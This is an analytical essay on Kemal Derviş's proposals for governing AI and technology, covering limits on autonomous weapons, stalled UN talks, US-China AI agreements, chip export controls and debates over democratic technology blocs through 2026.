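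Military AI is also difficult to separate from other AI. A program that recognises vehicles in satellite pictures can help plan roads or choose targets. The United Nations (2018) wrote in its magazine, the UN Chronicle, that technologies were merging in ways that created new civil and military uses. Coulibaly and Derviş recognised the difficulty and expected such dual-use technologies to make even peace and war harder to define.

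These objections are weaker against limits on use than against limits on possession. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which Derviş took as his model in 2018, restricts which countries may have the weapons. But the treaty he proposed would have limited the use of robot soldiers, and a government can accept such a rule without giving up its civilian software. There is a precedent in lasers, which have many civilian uses. The UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people, as Ethics & International Affairs (2017) notes. The article also quotes a definition of autonomous weapons based on what they do, which is that once launched, they "can select targets and apply force without meaningful human control".

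Even then, investigators have to find out whether a human was in control. A blinded soldier is evidence that someone used a laser, but the damage from a drone strike may not show whether a person approved it. Investigators would need the drone's records, which the attacking army holds. Counting hardware might help with the most advanced systems, since developers train them in very large data centres, but it would help less with a finished program small enough to run on the weapon itself.

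In the two columns and the 2020 essay, Derviş did not say who would inspect military software, what level of capability would bring a system under the rules, or what would happen to a country that broke them. The 2022 overview with Coulibaly does not settle these points either. The 2020 essay mentions the cost of monitoring only in passing, though monitoring may be the most expensive part of regulating AI weapons and might require governments to reveal military secrets.

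Derviş's lack of detail on AI is striking, given that he had calculated Security Council votes to a tenth of a percentage point. He and Strauss proposed "circuit-breakers" for pandemics, but he did not suggest a similar scheme for AI, which might specify which incidents a government must report and when it must suspend a system.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

The agreements and talks in place by late 2026 cover parts of what Derviş proposed, but none sets a binding limit on AI weapons.

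| Arrangement | Who takes part | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | UN members | Not binding |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Gives advice only |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | 128 countries | No rules yet, and the status of any future text is open |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | No treaty |
| Understanding on human control of military decisions | United States and China | Officials have described it, but no joint text sets it out |

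Coulibaly and Derviş had hoped that the UN's Summit of the Future, which the Secretary-General first proposed for 2023, would boldly renew multilateralism. At the summit in September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that included creating a scientific panel on AI. The panel's 40 members assess evidence about AI and cannot make rules, but the United States still voted against their appointment.

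The talks on autonomous weapons come closest to Derviş's 2018 proposal. They take place under the same convention that prohibits blinding lasers, and all 128 member countries have to agree. More than 100 of them wanted new law, and a group of seven, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

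The conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate legal rules on AI weapons. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

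Derviş preferred large majorities to vetoes, which would have changed how this vote was decided but perhaps not the result. Over three-quarters of the countries wanted new law. Under his 2005 formula for the Security Council, Russia alone could not have stopped them, but the United States, which Løvold also holds responsible, could have blocked any decision that needed four-fifths of the votes.

If the majority had gone ahead anyway, the treaty would still not have bound Russia or the United States unless they joined, and Coulibaly and Derviş wanted weapons rules to include rivals. Requiring consensus keeps rivals in the negotiations but lets any of them strip the text of substance. A majority can write a strong text without them, but the most heavily armed countries can then ignore it, as the United States did when it stayed out of the landmine ban. Such a treaty may still put pressure on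 countries outside it, but it would not be the mutual restraint the two wanted.

The economist Masood Ahmed argued in *Climate, global governance, and technology* (Ahmed, Bahar and colleagues, 2023), a collection in Derviş's memory, that a comprehensive new order was out of reach for at least a decade. He proposed separate arrangements for urgent problems such as AI, each built around the countries whose cooperation is essential, starting with the United States and China.

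After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should always remain under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

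US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Without a text, it is unclear whether a person must approve every strike or only the general plan of an attack, and other countries cannot join the agreement.

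The incident channel is more modest and probably easier to use. It addresses the danger of misjudging an opponent, which Derviş raised in 2020 when discussing nuclear weapons. If an AI system in one country damages a network in the other, officials can explain that it was an accident before anyone retaliates. This doesn't require them to agree on what counts as an AI weapon or let inspectors see their software, although each side still has to decide whether to believe the other.

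## Did Derviş think a US-China technology split could be avoided?

Until mid-2021, Derviş argued that governments could avoid a technology split by agreeing on worldwide rules. By February 2022 he expected democracies and autocracies to follow different rules on artificial intelligence, data and cybersecurity, and he accepted this as necessary to protect political freedoms. He still wanted both sides to cooperate on climate change, pandemics and arms control, so the split he expected was partial.

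### Three ways to organise the world economy

In his September 2018 column for Project Syndicate, Derviş compared three international systems. The first consisted of bilateral deals without common rules. Donald Trump seemed to prefer it, believing that the United States would get better terms by negotiating alone. Derviş expected it to lead to rounds of retaliation that would hurt even the strongest country, and probably to wars. The second was the existing system, in which bodies such as the WTO and the IMF set global rules. In the third, the world had given up on global rules, and regional or like-minded groups each wrote their own.

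Derviş saw the attraction of separate rules, because countries want different things. Americans and Europeans, for example, give privacy different priority, so in theory each side could have its own privacy law. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, protects people in the EU even if an American company holds their data. A company with customers on both sides of the Atlantic therefore has to run two systems or apply the stricter rules to everyone. Derviş wrote that the two economies were too closely connected for separate laws to work smoothly. He concluded that groups of like-minded countries were useful but could not replace global rules, which new technology would make more necessary.

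The privacy example supports his argument less than he wanted. Two privacy regimes made transatlantic business more expensive but did not stop it. The United States and the EU are also allies and democracies, so the example suggests that countries can share political values and still disagree about technology.

### The case against blocs

The pandemic and the American restrictions on Huawei prompted Derviş to return to the question in his June 2020 column for Project Syndicate. He accepted that countries would want more reliable suppliers. Very large economies could afford to diversify, but the cost would be prohibitive for small and medium-sized ones. Two big blocs, one around the United States and one around China, would reduce that cost, since each would contain many suppliers.

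He rejected the idea anyway, because most countries would have to choose a side and would lose much of their freedom to act. Politics would intrude further into trade, and the international order would lose legitimacy. Worst of all, the blocs would make the rivalry permanent and so threaten peace. He thought a third bloc of the EU and other countries that favour cooperation would do little to help.

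In *The Coming Global Technology Fracture*, Rodrik (2020) described how the Huawei dispute pushed other countries towards such a choice. Besides restricting Huawei at home, the United States pressed foreign governments not to work with it and then banned American companies from selling chips to its supply chain anywhere in the world. That affected telephone companies using Huawei's equipment in at least 170 countries, including BT and Deutsche Telekom. Poor African countries, which depended on Huawei's cheaper products, were perhaps hit hardest.

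Ngaire Woods was less worried about blocs. In her Blavatnik School of Government article, *Multilateralism will survive the great fracture*, she pointed out that smaller states had gained some influence within Cold War alliances. American security priorities shaped much of the IMF's lending, but European and other governments influenced its rules in the 1980s. She thought alliances led by the United States and China could restrain the two powers in the same way. This is a fair reply to Derviş's claim about lost freedom, at least for countries with a seat in their alliance's institutions, but it is less helpful to a country that wants both Chinese telephone networks and American software.

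### A club of democracies?

In November 2020, Derviş doubted that a formal club of democracies would work as a fallback if global rules were out of reach. His doubt came from the club that already existed, the Community of Democracies, which Madeleine Albright, the former US secretary of state, and the Polish politician Bronisław Geremek had conceived. By 2020 its Governing Council included Hungary, whose prime minister, Viktor Orbán, openly derided liberal democracy.

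Derviş saw two difficulties with a club of liberal democracies. Its founders could agree on entry criteria, perhaps modelled on those of the EU, but foreign policy would influence how they applied them. A country might also stop being a liberal democracy after joining, and the club would lose credibility unless it could suspend or expel such members. The EU had struggled to do this with Hungary. Derviş preferred to let citizens' groups promote democratic values across borders while governments cooperated through the UN, where every country is a member.

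In April 2021 Derviş was still looking for areas where the United States and China could work together. *Can Multilateral Cooperation Coexist with Great-Power Rivalry?* (Derviş and Strauss 2021) discussed three American initiatives: $650 billion in new IMF reserve assets, a global minimum tax on large companies, and more ambitious climate targets. China supported the new reserves, and the IMF issued them that August. But none of the three required either country to help the other with advanced technology.

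### What 250 experts thought

The survey of 250 experts that Derviş and Strauss published in July 2021 covered values and blocs in addition to its question on new technology. Only 17 percent of respondents worked in government or international organisations. About 56 percent came from the Global North, the richer countries, and 44 percent from the Global South.

They rated the multilateral system's effectiveness at 4.7 out of 10. While 81 percent thought the need for effective multilateralism had grown over the previous two decades, 69 percent thought the system had become less effective. The table shows their answers on values, technology and division.

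| Statement | All | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal values exist, and the multilateral system should promote them | 75% | 81% | 68% |
| Values differ between cultures, and the system should not try to represent them | 17% | 10% | 24% |
| Failure to keep up with new technology is one of the three biggest challenges | 47% | 51% | 49% |
| The system should avoid judging countries' political regimes (agreement, 0–10) | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
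| The world will probably split into US and Chinese poles within about a decade (0–10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Fragmentation is a fundamental threat to cooperation (0–10) | 6.9 | 6.7 | 7.5 |

The technology figures look odd because the overall share is lower than both regional shares. That is possible only if people who gave no region chose this answer much less often.

Derviş and Strauss called the support for universal values remarkable. But the question combined two claims, that universal values exist and that the multilateral system should promote them, so the answers do not show how many people accepted only the first. Nor do the answers support forming separate groups, because most respondents wanted the common system to promote values, and respondents on average saw fragmentation as a serious threat, especially those in the South.

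Derviş had not yet changed his position. He and Strauss wrote in the survey report that the world urgently needed global rules for cyberspace, AI and biotechnology, and that groups of like-minded countries could not adequately replace a global system.

### The change of 2021–22

Derviş's tone changed later in 2021, as President Biden prepared a summit of democracies. In Project Syndicate's *Biden's two types of multilateralism*, he distinguished cooperation based on interests, such as limiting climate change, from cooperation based on values. He argued that countries with common values trust each other more but may miss out on material gains from dealing with other countries. He still opposed a formal alliance of democracies and wanted Biden to invite a wide range of governments, but he now called competition with autocracy "not just unavoidable, but welcome".

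In their chapter for Coulibaly and Derviş's February 2022 collection, Derviş and Tocci wrote that cooperation on climate, pandemics and nuclear proliferation had to overcome the value divide, the split between liberal democracies and autocracies over political rights and freedoms. They did not think that rules on AI, data, communications and cybersecurity could overcome it, and thought that international rules in these fields would probably develop within like-minded groups.

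Derviş and Tocci reasoned that regulating technology directly affects political rights. A shared standard for facial recognition, for example, has to specify when the police may search a crowd for a particular face. A democracy that compromised on this with a government that tracks dissidents would give up the rights the standard was meant to protect. They compared this to asylum, where countries may not send people back to places where they would face torture. In 2018 Derviş had treated differences in rules mainly as differences in preference, on which countries can often compromise.

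The result was a two-layer system. A global layer, including China and Russia, would deal with shared dangers and with arms control for new technology. A "thicker" layer would contain detailed market rules for countries with similar political values. The leading democracies of North and South would agree on these rules and invite every country willing to accept them, so the group would be open in principle.

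Coulibaly and Derviş acknowledged that this would fragment markets. A developer of medical AI might have to train its program on separate sets of patient data and pass two different safety reviews, which would raise costs and could keep the product out of small markets. They accepted this fragmentation because countries make different political choices, and they hoped that more fields would become global in the long run.

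The change was smaller than it first appears, because Derviş had always allowed some room for like-minded groups and never gave up on global limits for AI weapons. But in 2018 he thought AI use in general needed a global ethics, whereas by 2022 he expected worldwide agreement mainly on its military use. He also remained committed to universal institutions. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, he and Ocampo again argued for reforming the Security Council in *Will Ukraine's tragedy spur UN Security Council reform?*, published by Project Syndicate.

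It is hard to tell how much of the new position came from Tocci. But Derviş had already moved in this direction in his own 2021 column, and he restated the argument in the overview he wrote with Coulibaly.

### Would democracies of North and South agree?

Amrita Narlikar, an international relations scholar, went further in her chapter for the same collection. She argued that a system open to all countries would produce only shallow agreements, because governments would not depend on rivals they distrusted. She concluded that democracies should integrate more deeply with each other and build secure supply chains for strategic goods. This might mean departing from the WTO's most-favoured-nation rule, under which a member must offer all other members the trade terms it gives its best-treated partner.

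Narlikar's main example was India, and she pointed to its own traditions of pluralism and human rights, some of which extend rights to all living beings. Northern governments often treat liberal values as Western and either lecture the South about them or avoid the subject. India also has strong security reasons to distrust China, since the two countries fought a deadly border clash in 2020.

Yet India and China often work together on trade, and they took the same side at the 2021 climate conference. Narlikar attributed this to mistakes by the North and a shared sense that the economic rules are unfair to the South. The two countries may also cooperate because economic interests outweigh political values. If so, a group of democracies would be less stable than she hoped.

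Deciding which countries belong is also a long-standing problem. Derviş and Tocci named India among the countries where democracy was weakening, while Narlikar, in another chapter of the same book, replied to such criticism that India's liberal values run deeper than any one government. Governments will find it much harder to agree on who belongs, because they have trade at stake.

### Thin rules or binding ones?

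Rodrik doubted that even democracies should aim for one set of rules. Common rules make trade cheaper, but separate ones let each country follow its own preferences and try different approaches, so he wanted a patchwork of national rules. Under his principles, the United States could close its own market to Huawei but had no right to decide for other countries.

Rodrik (2023), in *Reimagining the Global Economic Order*, explained a scheme he had developed with Stephen Walt to keep such a patchwork peaceful. Governments would sort policies into four categories: actions that are prohibited, problems to settle by negotiation, actions each country may take alone, and matters that need worldwide governance. They would not have to agree beforehand on which category a policy belongs in. Rodrik expected most technology disputes to end in countries acting alone, but countries would have to keep their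 measures proportionate to the harm they faced and could not use them to gain a strategic advantage.

His model for how rivals could examine a security claim together was a British centre that checked Huawei's equipment every year. Its board included senior officials and a Huawei representative, and it had to publish any concerns with its reasons. In 2019 it reported that Huawei's software posed risks to British networks. Britain banned the company from its 5G network in July 2020, but Rodrik conceded that American pressure may have mattered more than the centre's work.

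Others still hoped for binding global rules. A 2021 Project Syndicate article predicted a limited technology split in the medium term, because full self-sufficiency would be extremely expensive. Chip production relies on hundreds of inputs from around the world. The American share of chip output had fallen from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent, while China imported about $300 billion worth of chips a year and used roughly half of them in goods for export. The article proposed trade agreements with chapters on technology, and faster transfer of technology to poorer countries.

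These figures show that both powers would lose from a complete break, but not that either would accept binding rules. A government that fears its rival will cut off its chip supply may sign an agreement, or it may build its own factories instead. By 2021 both countries were building up their own industries.

### Can the two layers stay separate?

The two-layer system needs a workable line between market rules and arms control, but hospitals and armies can use the same advanced AI chips and models. If the United States refuses to sell such chips to China, it limits a possible weapon and also holds back a commercial competitor, and China cannot easily tell which purpose mattered more.

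Rules in one layer can therefore damage trust in the other. A government that believes its rival wants to cripple its industry has less reason to let inspectors see its military software. Rodrik thought American measures against China's technology industry would make China feel threatened and respond in ways that seemed to confirm American fears.

Derviş and Tocci acknowledged that the EU and the United States could not reach their climate goals without relying on China's lead in solar power and energy storage. But both were becoming reluctant to depend on China in strategic sectors, and a European ban on goods made with forced labour could affect solar products from Xinjiang.

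Another difficulty is that members of a like-minded group have different commercial interests. In the collection by Ahmed and colleagues, Domenico Lombardi described American efforts to separate trade that affects national security from trade that does not. Security concerns had stopped a Dutch technology company from selling to China, while a large German company had reportedly exported technology to China that had both civilian and military uses. Lombardi thought the approach could last only if the Western countries shared its costs more fairly.

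Galip Kemal Özhan's essay in the same collection illustrates those costs. In a model he built with two colleagues, sanctions reduced Russian consumption almost twice as much when other countries joined them, but the countries that joined always suffered losses. Sanctions on Russia are much broader than controls on chips, so the model's figures do not apply to chip controls. But countries probably face the same incentive to let their partners give up sales instead.

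### What happened in 2025 and 2026

American chip controls showed how hard it is to decide which countries belong in a group. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule that divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, would have had nearly free access to advanced AI chips, while China and Russia would have had almost none. Limits would have applied to all other countries, including large democracies such as India and Brazil and even some EU members, such as Poland. The eighteen partners were trusted allies, a much narrower group than the one Narlikar or Derviş had in mind.

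The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. That August it agreed to let the American companies Nvidia and AMD sell less powerful AI chips in China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Taking a share of the revenue does not reduce any danger the chips pose, so bargains of this kind make it harder to present export controls as arms control.

The controls were also hard to enforce. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate in December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

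China proposed export controls of its own in October 2026. The draft covered 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers was exempt. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

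So far the US-China split looks more like the limited one that the 2021 article predicted than like two closed blocs. Both powers restrict selected technologies, and they were still discussing AI safety with each other in late 2026. But each decided alone which technologies to restrict, rather than through the global arms control or the shared democratic rules that Derviş wanted.

Derviş and Tocci's model for the democratic layer, the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, fared badly. They thought the council, set up in 2021, was precisely the kind of forum that democracies should develop. Its ministers met six times, most recently in April 2024, and worked on matters such as AI standards and export controls. They did not meet in 2025, after Trump returned to office, and tariffs dominated relations between the two sides.

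Derviş's warning about Hungary also applies to the United States, which was a much more important member. A group that relies on common values is vulnerable to elections, and if its largest member leaves, it loses most of its market and many of its chips. Devex's *As the rules of global cooperation shift, here is plan B* (2025) still favoured cooperation among like-minded countries, but in coalitions without a fixed structure. In an essay for the IMF (2025), the economist Danny Quah put less weight on goodwill, arguing that cooperation will last only if each country visibly gains from taking part.
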